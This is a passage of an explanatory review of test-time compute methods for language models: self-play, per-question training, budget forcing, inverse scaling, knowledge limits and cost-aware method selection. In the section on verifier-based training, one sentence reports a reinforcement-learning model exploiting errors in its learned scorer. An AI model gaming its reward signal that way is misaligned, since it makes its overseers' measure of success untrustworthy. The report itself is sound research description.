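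The team also tested ACE, a context optimisation method that improves the prompt without changing the model's weights. After each attempt, the model uses the test results to revise a written list of lessons for later attempts. ACE improved over time when the tests were informative, but without a verifier it had no feedback and stayed at the original model's level.

The evidence comes from one model and 28 problems, and the methods used different amounts of computation. Some of the gain may come from general programming practice, since the similarity between the text of the practice problems and that of the target problem peaked early and then fell.

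### Does the Python interpreter provide an external reward?

The interpreter never scores an answer to the target problem, so Test-Time Self-Play has no external reward in the sense used here. He et al. would probably call its reward external, because they classify training on self-written programming tasks that way when the reward comes from running code. A user with no tests for the target problem can still use self-play, but only in a field where a program can check the practice problems, which would exclude legal memos, for example.

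The interpreter also can't check whether a practice problem is relevant to the target problem. If the proposer writes a program intended to find the largest divisor, but the program finds the smallest, the rewritten statement will describe finding the smallest. The tests will be correct, but the exercise may no longer help with the target.

### Training on self-written solutions

Query-conditioned self-training (QueST) adapts a model to a single question without a reward or an interpreter. In *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (Song, Seo and colleagues, 2026), the model writes five problems similar to the user's question, with unchecked solutions. It then learns to reproduce these solutions through ordinary supervised training, which takes 10 updates to a small adapter, or 40 for AIME problems. After answering the original question, the model returns to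 its original weights for the next one.

QueST raised the average accuracy of six models on seven mathematics benchmarks by 5.8 to 7.2 points. Two earlier methods, which train a model to increase its certainty or the probability it assigns to the question's text, changed the averages by less than 2.1 points. On GPQA-Diamond, QueST raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 22.2% to 47.0%, but the starting score is below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of this gain may come from the model stating its answers properly.

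Most of the benefit does not seem to come from training. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 53.4% |
| Unrelated practice problems, no training | 58.0% |
| Unrelated practice problems, with training | 58.8% |
| Related practice problems, no training | 66.6% |
| Related practice problems, with training | 68.6% |

The version without training, which presumably had the practice problems and solutions in its prompt, achieved 13.2 of the 15.2 points gained. Training added only two points, or ten problems out of 500, which could be due to chance. Writing related examples before answering may be nearly as effective as changing the weights. Song and colleagues also warn that an ambiguous or mistaken question can produce misleading practice problems.

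### The cost of training for each problem

TTRL made 10 passes through MATH-500 and 80 through AIME 2024, generating 64 answers per problem in each pass. This required 640 answers for each MATH-500 problem and 5,120 for each AIME problem, plus the weight updates, which ran on eight A100 graphics processors. Some of this computation can benefit other problems, since training on one benchmark also improved results on the others.

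Test-Time Self-Play starts over for each target problem. Its 50 steps involve 19,200 attempts at practice problems, not counting the work of writing those problems. At up to 16,384 tokens each, the attempts could use as many as 315 million tokens. Most of the improvement came within the first ten steps, so a run could stop after about 3,840 attempts. But at the measured success rates, 3,840 plain attempts at each of the 28 targets would almost certainly include a correct program for every one. Self-play is therefore worth the compute only when no reliable test can identify the correct program.

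QueST takes far less computation, using five practice problems and at most a few dozen updates on a single H200 processor. It scored higher than voting among up to 64 answers on three benchmarks while using fewer tokens, although the token count excludes the computation for weight updates. All three methods also need access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial chatbots don't have.

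## Does longer reasoning within one answer remove the need for a scorer?

A reasoning model can try an approach, check it and start again within a single answer. It needs no scorer while answering, but it usually learned to work this way from an external reward during training. The benefit of longer reasoning depends on whether the model can detect its mistakes, whether it has the necessary knowledge, and how long its attempts were in training.

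Suppose a model has to find the smallest positive number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. It may write down 2, 7 and 12, reject each because it leaves the wrong remainder when divided by 7, and then reach 17, which passes both tests. This working, called a chain of thought, contains several candidates, a check and a selection. Best-of-N would instead generate the candidates as separate answers and use a scorer to check them and select one.

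Developers train models to produce long chains mainly through the reinforcement learning described earlier, which rewards attempts that end in the known answer. The reward doesn't depend on whether an attempt checks its work or changes course, but attempts that do so succeed more often on hard problems, so they become more common. Wu gives the example of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose chains grew longer during training as its accuracy rose. In prompted revision, by contrast, a user or program asks for each further round.

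### Learning from rewards or from examples

A model can also learn long reasoning by imitating written solutions, including their false starts. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this with learning from correctness labels. The paper calls a method verifier-free if it trains the model on $n$ correct solutions from an expert, such as a stronger model. A verifier-based method gets correctness labels for $n$ of the model's own attempts and uses them for reinforcement learning or to train a scorer.

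The model has a budget of $H$ tokens per problem. It earns nothing until it has written a correct solution, and then one point for each token left in the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a correct solution that takes 300 earns about 700 points.

The theorem assumes two things about the model before this training. Its attempts at the same problem must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer, which the paper calls heterogeneity. The model must also have a reasonable chance of scoring well above its own average, which the paper calls anti-concentration. If $J$ is the average score, then

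$$J_{\text{verifier-based}}-J_{\text{verifier-free}}=\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{H}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Omega$ means "at least proportional to", leaving aside logarithmic factors. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the budget, the gap grows at least as fast as $\sqrt H$.

An imitator is trained on solutions with detours of many lengths and has no signal about which detours were worthwhile, so its shortfall shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$. A verifier-based method has labels that show which attempts succeed early, so its shortfall shrinks as $1/n$.

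The highest possible score is about $H$, so if the budget and the data both quadruple, the guaranteed gap of $\sqrt H$ doubles in points but halves as a share of the maximum. The result describes the worst case over a family of possible experts, so imitating a particular expert may work better.

In an artificial task, the small model GPT-2 XL had to produce a hidden pattern of five tokens. Reinforcement learning stayed close to the expert's performance as the budget grew, while imitation fell further behind. At the largest budgets, the reinforcement-learning model also did slightly worse, probably because it exploited errors in its learned scorer. Imitation did better when the starting model's attempts varied little.

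The mathematics experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. For imitation, the team joined several wrong solutions and a correct one into a single chain. The verifier-based method was best-of-N with a scorer trained on correctness labels. It used test-time compute about eight times as efficiently as imitation. It led by 2.6 points on problems where the model's solutions varied moderately and by 4.7 where they varied most, but trailed by 2.1 where they varied least. Best-of-N uses its scorer while answering, so these results cannot show that a reward-trained chain does well without a scorer.

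The theorem also doesn't cover majority voting or aggregation. "Verifier-free" describes how a model was trained, whereas voting and aggregation are ways of using a model after training. If a model is trained with rewards, the theorem gives no reason to expect a vote among its answers to scale badly.

### Choosing to think longer and having to

A reasoning model learns in training when to end its reasoning, which it does by producing a special marker. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how software can override this with budget forcing, the technique used in the model s1-32B from early 2025. If the reasoning passes a chosen limit, the program inserts the end marker to make the model answer. To lengthen the reasoning, the program suppresses the marker and appends the word "Wait".

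s1-32B was trained on only 1,000 questions, with reasoning written by a Google model. Its accuracy rose with the number of thinking tokens, which seemed to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's o1 with little training data. Wu found that accuracy rose mainly because the lower token limits cut answers short. Three other models showed a similar curve, and two of them had no training on long reasoning.

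Appending "Wait" did much less. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-V3 went from 28.3% to 30.0% after one "Wait" and stayed there after a second. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8% with no "Wait", with one and with two. Qwen2.5-72B rose from 15.6% to 18.9%, but that is only about three more correct answers in 90 attempts. Between 70% and 99% of answers did not change after a "Wait". With s1, accuracy began to fluctuate after the fourth "Wait", as the model switched back and forth on the same problems.

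In the comparison by Setlur and colleagues, using a trained scorer to choose among many short answers also beat budget forcing on s1 at the same number of tokens. Budget forcing lengthens the model's reasoning but gives it no new information about whether its first answer was wrong.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In their 2025 inverse-scaling experiments, Gema and colleagues tested forced and natural reasoning lengths separately. In the forced version, the prompt asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In the natural version, they drew five answers to each question without mentioning length, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared the accuracy of each rank.

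On the counting questions with irrelevant numbers, Claude Opus 4 became less accurate as its answers got longer, both when the prompt set the length and when the model chose it. When the question contained five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest natural answers, but it showed no such fall when the prompt set the length. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable. The results for natural lengths are weaker evidence that longer answers reduce accuracy, since an answer may be long because the model had already made a mistake. Claude Opus 4's decline when the prompt set the length is harder to explain this way.

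Some questions resembled famous puzzles but had trivial answers. One mentioned a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The models often recognised the birthday paradox and applied its mathematics. Adding distractions could help o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In a more practical task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Including examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, longer reasoning had mixed effects when the prompt set the length, but when the models chose the length themselves, longer answers were consistently less accurate. The shortest solutions worked through the clues systematically,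 while the longest tried many hypotheses and doubted sound deductions.

Longer reasoning did not lower accuracy on four standard sets of arithmetic problems, including GSM8K, so it doesn't generally make models worse at simple mathematics. The failures occurred when the prompt contained irrelevant material that the model could reason about.

### Thinking cannot supply a missing fact

Longer reasoning is more limited on questions about obscure facts. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions, without search or other tools. They increased the reasoning through the models' own settings or by appending "Wait". The prompt told most models to answer only if they were sure, so those models could decline.

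More reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of the models. Accuracy hardly changed for o4-mini when it used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on one benchmark when effort rose from low to medium, but nothing more at high effort. The two Gemini 2.5 models gained over six points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely because the smallest budgets had cut their reasoning short.

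Wrong answers often became more frequent. The table shows how much their share of all SimpleQA questions rose from the lowest to the highest effort.

| Model | Increase in wrong answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9 points |
| o3-mini | 12 points |
| GPT-5 mini | Over 15 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 25 points |

The share of questions a model gets wrong is the share it attempts times its error rate on those attempts. If a model attempts 40 of 100 questions and gets half of them wrong, it gives 20 wrong answers. If longer reasoning leads it to attempt 70 at the same error rate, it gives 35. For GPT-OSS-20B, 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA were on questions it had declined at low effort. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but in 93% of the improved cases it declined to answer rather than answering correctly.

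A guess can turn into an answer as a model reasons. In one case, GPT-OSS-20B first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then added made-up supporting details and finally gave the wrong year fairly confidently. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias. They also found that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17% of the way through at high effort. This finding is weaker support than it seems, because the reasoning at high effort was over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared after more tokens.

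They also prove a limit for facts that a model cannot infer from anything else, such as a stranger's birthday. Let $A$ be the correct answer, $\hat p$ the trained model, $T$ everything the model writes about question $c$, and $\hat R$ its final answer. If $I$ measures how much information one quantity carries about another, then

$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;T\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c).$$

The final answer cannot contain more information about the fact than the model already had. If there are $m$ equally likely answers, the chance of error is at least

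$$1-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m}.$$

For a birthday with 365 possible dates and a model that knows nothing about it, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess is wrong 99.7% of the time, but no amount of reasoning can bring the error rate below it. The same limit applies to voting, self-refinement and aggregation, as long as they use only the model. A search tool removes the limit by supplying new information. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions that require finding obscure documents, more computation raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search, and cut its wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by over ten percentage points.

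These models date from 2025 or earlier. The closest evidence on newer models is about legal judgement rather than factual recall. In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked five models to sort Chinese criminal cases into prosecution or one of three kinds of non-prosecution. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give the four categories equal weight.

| Model | Least reasoning | Best setting | Most reasoning |
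|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

All five models gained from some reasoning, and four scored best below the highest reasoning setting. GPT-5.4's score collapsed in every category, as it would if answers were missing or unfinished, so the collapse may not reflect worse judgement. The case files contain the relevant facts, so reasoning about them for longer can help a model. It is not yet known whether newer models still give more wrong answers with longer reasoning when they lack the relevant facts.

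### Gains beyond the computation used in training

Even when the information is available, a model may not be able to use more reasoning than it used in training. Tillman calls continued improvement past that point compute extrapolation. He defines a reference amount $N$ such that tasks that each use at most $N$ together account for 99% of all training computation, which keeps one unusually long training task from distorting the comparison. A model extrapolates if it still improves at $10N$ or $1{,}000N$.

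He proposes two measurements, a ceiling and a slope. The ceiling is the multiple of $N$ at which improvement ends. The slope is the gain beyond $N$ divided by the gain that the earlier curve predicts. Suppose accuracy is 40% at $N$, and the curve up to that point predicts 50% at $10N$. If the model scores 46% at $10N$, it has gained six of the ten predicted points, so the slope is 0.6.

Tillman's claim that early reasoning models mostly stopped improving near $N$ fits other evidence. According to *Reasoning Cache* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning do not reliably keep improving when their reasoning runs much longer than it did in training. Earlier remedies extended the gains to around three or four times the training budget, after which the models became wordy and repetitive.

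To test the effect directly, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt, once on hard contest mathematics and once on the easier GSM8K. They measured accuracy after each run on AIME problems at different token limits.

| Token limit when answering | Before this training | After training on hard problems | After training on easy problems |
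|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.3% | 22.7% | 2.8% |
| 8,000 | 9.2% | 50.4% | 20.7% |
| 16,000 | 34.2% | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.4% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| 64,000 | 78.8% | 56.5% | 72.0% |

Training on hard problems greatly improved performance at the token limit used in training but reduced it at much larger limits. Attempts that reached the limit without an answer received no reward, so the updates favoured short chains of reasoning. When the model trained on easy problems, fewer attempts reached the limit, and the model kept more of its ability to use extra tokens. The same reversal appeared in two other small models and in all 18 of the main mathematics runs.

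When the team appended "Wait" up to four times to the output of a version trained with a 4,000-token limit, its accuracy on AIME at the 64,000-token limit did not improve, so the model hadn't merely learned to stop early. Training a model to imitate reasoning that the team had artificially cut short caused a similar loss, but training it to imitate naturally short reasoning did not. The length limit therefore seems to matter more than reinforcement learning itself.

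Shorter reasoning can also be an advantage. On LiveCodeBench, the version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with the 8,000-token limit used about 8,300 tokens per answer, while the original model at the highest limit used 38,300 and was only one point more accurate.

These results qualify the practical lesson of the Setlur theorem. Training with rewards can help a model use a given budget well, but the theorem compares methods trained for that budget and gives no guarantee for a larger one.

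Evidence about the strongest models is less direct. Tillman believes that many methods may have no absolute ceiling or an extremely high one. Outsiders can't easily check this, because they don't know how much computation the laboratories used per task in training. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that agents' success on cybersecurity tasks rose steadily with the budget per task. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it covers. The two findings are compatible, since agents can gather new information by running commands. Neither finding shows where a model's gains end relative to its training.

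### Context length and wrong turns

A single chain of reasoning must also fit in the model's context, the amount of text it can process at once. Even with 64,000 tokens, the original Qwen3.5-4B ran out of room on 45% of LiveCodeBench problems and about 7% of AIME problems. Longer training attempts would help, but the compute they require can grow with the square of their length, so developers limit it. Tillman expects better context management and teams of agents to raise the limit, and both approaches spread the work beyond one continuous chain.

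Whether one long chain is better than several short ones depends on what the extra tokens do. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) starts from a simple model in which each additional block of tokens is a fresh chance of success, as in repeated sampling. That model leaves out the progress made in an unfinished attempt, which may already contain a good strategy and need only more tokens to carry it out.

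Suppose a model has a 20% chance per block of tokens of finding the right strategy, and then needs four more blocks to write the proof. In one chain of 20 blocks, it can find the strategy in any of the first 16, which gives a 97% chance of finishing. Four separate chains of five blocks each use the same number of tokens, but each must find the strategy in its first block, so the chance that at least one finishes is only 59%.

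The advantage reverses if the model tends to stick with a wrong approach. If half of all chains start with a fatal mistake and never abandon it, extra reasoning cannot raise a single chain's success rate above 50%. With four independent chains, there is a 94% chance that at least one avoids such a mistake at the start. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse if it leaves the model with fewer distinct approaches, as in some of the coverage results above.

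Small errors also accumulate, as they do in step-by-step search. Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on four classes of arithmetic and algorithmic problems. As the problems grew, the answers became longer and the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially. One would expect this pattern if each step carried a small risk of an error that the model never corrects. Larger models could handle larger problems, but with diminishing returns.

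A second reasoning chain can avoid the mistake that led the first to a wrong answer, but getting one final answer from the two again requires a vote, a scorer or a model that can merge them.

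## Which method gives the most accuracy for a fixed budget?

No method is best for every model, task and budget, and sometimes the budget is better spent on a single answer from a stronger model. A fair comparison has to count all the resources each method uses, not just the number of samples.

### What a count of samples leaves out

Choosing among answers can take as much compute as writing one. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded calls, made while developing the benchmark SELF-POT, in which a model used between 14,637 and 61,719 output tokens to choose among several candidates. One critique took 58,173 tokens, almost all of them reasoning, to produce 255 characters of text. Reading the candidates for aggregation adds a similar overhead, as described earlier.

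Memory traffic adds another cost. A model keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a cache and reads this cache again for each new token. Fetching the data often takes longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, include this in the cost of an answer. For N answers of $L$ tokens each and a short prompt, their formula reduces to

$$C\approx N\left[2PL+(r+I)\,D\,L^2\right],$$

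where $P$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the cache size per token and $r$ depends on the model's design. $I$ is the number of operations the chip can perform in the time it takes to fetch one unit of data. The second term is ten times as large for one chain of 10,000 tokens as for ten answers of 1,000.

Small models use more of the budget than their parameter counts suggest, because their key-value caches are large for their size. For 32,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B needs a cache of 3.5 gigabytes, about three times the size of the model. Qwen3-32B has over fifty times as many parameters but needs only 8 gigabytes. If only the arithmetic on the parameters counts, generating 8,000 tokens with a 14-billion-parameter model uses as much of the budget as generating 24,000 with a 4-billion-parameter one. When using the cache takes up most of the budget, the same 8,000 tokens are equivalent to only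 9,000 from the smaller model.

With Qwen3 models on AIME 2024, it was better to move up to the 14-billion-parameter model before using compute for longer or additional answers. For models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 7 billion parameters. Accounting for memory traffic when choosing a model cut the resources needed for the same accuracy by up to a factor of three.

These thresholds assume a data centre that serves many requests together, sharing the work of loading the model's weights. On a personal computer, loading the weights can take most of the time, which favours small models. The thresholds also depend on how the model uses its cache. When Sadhukhan and colleagues let models read only the most relevant parts of the cache, small models became competitive again. *Not All Bits Are Equal* finds a lower threshold when memory is the limit. Below the equivalent of 4 billion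 parameters stored at 8 bits each, using more memory for weights helped more than using it for longer answers. Above that size, longer answers helped more.

Waiting time is separate from total compute, and a vote among parallel answers can't finish until the longest one does. In tests by Agarwal and colleagues, eight parallel answers from QwQ-32B averaged about 13,000 tokens each, but the longest of the eight averaged 18,300.

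### Comparing methods at equal token counts

Agarwal and colleagues tested eight open models on three sets of AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, generating over 30 billion tokens. For QwQ-32B, voting among eight answers and beam search of width eight each used about 106,000 tokens per problem. Beam search scored 1.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond but 7, 13 and 27 points lower on the AIME sets. Across the models, wider beams left accuracy unchanged or reduced it. The search kept the partial solutions to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the result does not apply to beam search with a good step scorer.

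For large budgets, they recommend voting among as many answers as possible, whatever the type of model. For small budgets, their advice depends on whether the model benefits from long reasoning. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's long answers were right 45% of the time and its short ones 22%, so they recommend taking one ordinary answer. For models whose shorter answers are usually better, such as DeepSeek-R1, they recommend starting many answers at once and returning the first to finish.

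The reported token counts understate how much compute this last method uses. For QwQ-32B, the first answer finished after about 9,600 tokens, and the reported total was 10,400. But eight answers running side by side until the first one finishes produce about 77,000 tokens, so the total seems to leave out the unfinished answers. When those are included, returning the first answer cuts the wait by nearly half compared with voting but saves only about a quarter of the tokens.

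### Charging for every call

SELF-POT counts the dollar cost of every model call, including calls for judging and criticism. Yang and colleagues fixed the set of 350 tasks before testing any method on it: 60 contest mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated apps and 30 command-line tasks. They compared five cheaper models (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen3-Next-80B, GLM-5, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5) with a single answer from Claude Opus 5.5.

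In mathematics and programming, each cheaper model answered once, then used two or three other methods. In one method, the model produced two answers, and the choice between them was made by vote or by the example tests published with the programming problem. In another, the model produced three answers and picked the best itself. Two models with enough context also criticised and revised an answer. The methods had spending limits of two or four times the allowance for a single answer, but actual costs varied, so the comparison considers accuracy and cost together.

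Judging at first appeared to hurt results on the programming problems. The team then applied other selection rules to the same sets of three programs. The table gives the total results for all five models.

| Method | Correct, of 500 | Change from a single answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 419 | – |
| Judge, with no answer returned if judging fails | 376 | −8.6 points |
| Judge, with the first available program returned if judging fails | 437 | +3.6 points |
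| Selection by public examples | 453 | +6.8 points |

Many judging calls ended without a usable choice, and the original system submitted nothing in those cases, even when it already had a correct program. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55. In 27 of the other 33, there was no valid choice. Returning the first available program in such cases recovered 61 correct submissions across the five models without using extra compute.

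Selecting programs with the public examples worked better still, finding a correct program in 453 of the 457 sets known to contain one. This also cut model costs by 12% to 49%, depending on the model, because it replaced the judging call. Adding the judge back to break ties gave 452 correct submissions, one fewer than taking the earliest of the tied programs.

Mathematics problems come with no example tests. Of 292 sets of three answers, 209 contained at least one correct answer. Judging with the same safeguard was right 186 times and voting 182 times. That difference could easily be due to chance, and voting cost 12% to 21% less. A developer can measure the value of a judge by applying both methods to the same answers.

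Agents that act in apps or on a command line can't always discard a bad attempt, because their actions change the environment. In the revision method for these tasks, the model reviewed its progress after every two turns and added advice for itself. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, this reduced the number of completed app tasks from 78 to 55 of 160 and raised the cost per task from $0.020 to $0.030. With reviews, the agent failed 34 tasks it had completed without them and completed 11 it had failed. It solved three of the 30 command-line tasks without reviews and none with them, but three is too few to show much.

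Drafting several plans and carrying out one gave Flash a small gain, from 78 app tasks to 82 with two plans, but the average over the five models fell by 4.2 points. Much of that drop came from GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5, which often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so the drop is weak evidence of how well planning works when the calls succeed.

### More attempts or a stronger model?

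The table compares Flash with Opus 5.5 at DeepSeek's peak prices. The middle column shows the most accurate method that uses extra computation, or the cheapest one if several tie.

| Tasks | Flash, one attempt | Flash, extra computation | Opus 5.5, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76.7%, $0.051 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 95.0%, $0.103 |
| Programming | 99.0%, $0.013 | 99.0%, $0.027 | 93.0%, $0.028 |
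| App tasks | 48.8%, $0.020 | 51.3%, $0.020 | 92.5%, $0.097 |
| Command line | 10.0%, $0.307 | 10.0%, $0.363 | 43.3%, $1.930 |

On the 60 mathematics problems, Opus was cheaper and more accurate than Flash with extra computation. Generating three answers and using a judge raised Flash's score from 46 to 52. This cost an extra $0.125 per problem, or $7.50 for the set, which is $1.25 for each additional correct answer. Switching from Flash to Opus cost an extra $0.052 per problem, or $3.12 for the set, and added 11 correct answers at about $0.28 each.

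Flash costs $1.20 per million output tokens and Opus costs $20. But if output accounts for nearly all of the cost, Flash used about 42,000 tokens per answer and Opus about 5,000. One Flash answer therefore costs about half as much as one Opus answer, and three Flash answers cost more.

Flash costs about half as much outside peak hours. Generating three answers and using a judge then costs $0.088 per problem, which is less than Opus. Taking a vote among the three answers costs $0.072 per problem and yields 50 correct answers. At these prices, Flash is a reasonable choice for a user who can't afford Opus on every problem. However, each additional correct answer still costs more through extra computation (about $0.63) than through switching to Opus (about $0.42).

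In programming, Flash solved 99 of 100 problems with a single attempt at each, for less than half the price of Opus, which solved 93. Six of the Opus programs failed because they used numpy, a common library that the grading system lacked, and all six passed once the team installed it. Opus then matched Flash at 99, but Flash was still cheaper. Extra attempts could do little to improve either model's accuracy.

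Yang and colleagues ran each combination of model, method and task only once. Even Flash's six-answer gain in mathematics could be due to chance, given how many comparisons they made. The exact costs will also change with prices. But Flash completed 82 of the app tasks and Opus completed 148, a gap too large for chance or price changes to explain.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

A developer could compare many combinations of models, samples and checks in this way, but testing each one separately takes a lot of computation. Iyengar describes a planner, SPLIT, that predicts the results from a small pilot:

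1. Each available model answers a set of problems with known solutions several times, typically 8 to 64 times per problem. The scorer rates the answers.
2. The program estimates how difficulty varies, how often different models fail on the same problems, and how often the scorer accepts right and wrong answers.
3. For every combination that fits the budget, it predicts accuracy with the success formula for imperfect scorers, and picks the best.

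Iyengar tested the plans on problems that were not in the pilot. In each setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 percentage points of the best combination in hindsight. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short of the best combination in at least one setting.

| Fixed rule | Setting where it did badly | Loss | SPLIT's loss there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest model | MATH, simulated scorer | 12.4 points | 0.5 points |
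| Use the model with the most accuracy per unit of cost | MATH, simulated scorer | 19.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Judge each answer once | GPQA | 2.6 points | 0.02 points |
| Judge each answer nine times | GPQA | 3.8 points | 0.02 points |
| Reject software repairs scored below 0.5 | SWE-bench Verified | 2.6 points | 0.3 points |

The largest losses partly reflect how literally Iyengar applied the rules. When the budget was four units, the rule of always using the strongest model returned nothing and scored zero, because a single answer needed about eight. A developer would use a smaller model, as SPLIT did. On programming problems with real tests, always using the strongest model lost only 0.9 points and SPLIT lost 0.6, a difference that could be due to chance.

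The best rule also depends on how providers set prices. When all models cost the same per token, using the strongest one worked best on those problems, and SPLIT did about half a point worse. SPLIT stayed within 0.62 points of the best combination under all five pricing schemes tested, so its main advantage is avoiding large mistakes.

SPLIT can pick a good combination even when its accuracy forecasts are off, because an error that affects all combinations equally does not change their order. On the programming problems, its largest forecast errors averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but the combinations it picked were only 0.2 to 1.2 points less accurate than the best ones.

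The pilot takes computation that these budgets leave out. For MATH, 32 answers to each of 64 problems means 2,048 answers per model. The pilot is worthwhile if the system will answer many thousands of similar questions, but not if it will answer only a few dozen. The pilot problems and models must also resemble those in later use. A forecast that Iyengar based on older software agents badly underestimated newer ones.

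### Moving attempts to unsolved problems

A fixed plan gives every problem the same number of attempts, although easy ones need fewer. Zuo and Zhu (2025), in *Strategic Scaling of Test-Time Compute*, reallocate attempts as results come in. In each round, the model makes one attempt at every unsolved problem. A problem counts as solved once an answer scores above a threshold, and the rounds continue until the budget runs out.

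Suppose a model solves nine problems with probability 50% per attempt and a tenth with probability 2%. With an exact checker, solving all ten takes an average of $9\times2+50=68$ attempts if the model stops as soon as it solves each one. Giving every problem the 50 attempts that the hardest needs on average would take 500. Zuo and Zhu prove that, leaving aside logarithmic factors, the two budgets grow as

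$$\sum_i\frac{1}{p_i}\qquad\text{and}\qquad n\max_i\frac{1}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on problem $i$ and $n$ is the number of problems.

The measured gains depended on the scorer. On LiveCodeBench, where running the code showed whether an answer was right, a distilled DeepSeek model averaging eight attempts per problem solved 10 percentage points more problems with the method than with equal allocation. On MATH-500, where a reward model chose the final answer, two small Llama models averaging 16 attempts per problem gained only 1.4 and 2.5 points.

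The theorem assumes that an answer scores above the threshold exactly when it is correct. With a weaker scorer, the method stops working on a problem too early if a wrong answer scores above the threshold. The method can also waste attempts on problems that the model will never solve, so Zuo and Zhu limit the attempts per problem in some versions. Another version gives more attempts to problems with varied answers. Among the hardest MATH-500 problems, the model tended to give incomplete or badly formatted answers to those it never solved, and more varied answers to those it could solve.

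A system can also save attempts without a reward model by stopping once more than half of the answers agree. On AIME 2025, this improved accuracy by only 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30, with an average of eight attempts. In Iyengar's tests on CodeContests, stopping at the first accepted program and moving the unused budget to unsolved problems raised accuracy by only 0.56 points, partly because no model could solve most of the remaining problems.

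### Training a model for repeated sampling

A developer who plans to draw many answers can account for this before training the model. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) choose the model's size, its training data and the number of answers together, whereas earlier work, including the comparison by Snell and colleagues, took the trained models as given.

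Training a model with $P$ parameters on $W$ tokens takes about $6PW$ operations. Generating one token in each of $N$ parallel answers takes about $2PN$. With both budgets fixed, a model half the size can train on twice as much text and generate twice as many answers. The usual rule, Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is meant to produce the best model for a given training budget, and it doesn't account for the compute needed to use the model.

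Roberts and colleagues trained 21 small models for much longer than this rule recommends and compared them with more than 80 existing ones. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best of the new models had 37 million parameters, while the best conventionally trained model with the same training budget had 455 million. Judging by the budgets, the small model trained on about 115 billion tokens and made 27 attempts, while the larger one trained on about 9 billion and made two. The small model's coverage was 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for the larger one. Longer training also gave better results on the other seven tasks, though on some of them both models solved almost nothing. The small models still did better after further training on particular tasks, although the recommended number of training tokens per parameter was then somewhat lower.

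This result only appears to conflict with the advice to use larger models. Roberts and colleagues measured coverage, which assumes a perfect checker, and their budget formula leaves out memory traffic, which is substantial when small models write long answers. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters and gave short answers. The case for smaller, longer-trained models is therefore strongest for short answers that a program can check, and is untested for long reasoning.

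### A procedure for choosing a method

Together, these results suggest the following steps for a developer with a fixed budget:

1. Measure single answers first. Run each affordable model once on a few hundred representative problems with known solutions, and record accuracy, cost and waiting time. If one model is accurate enough, use the cheapest that is.
2. Before paying for extra attempts, check what a stronger model would cost. Compare the price of each additional correct answer, as in the Flash and Opus example, because prices per token can mislead.
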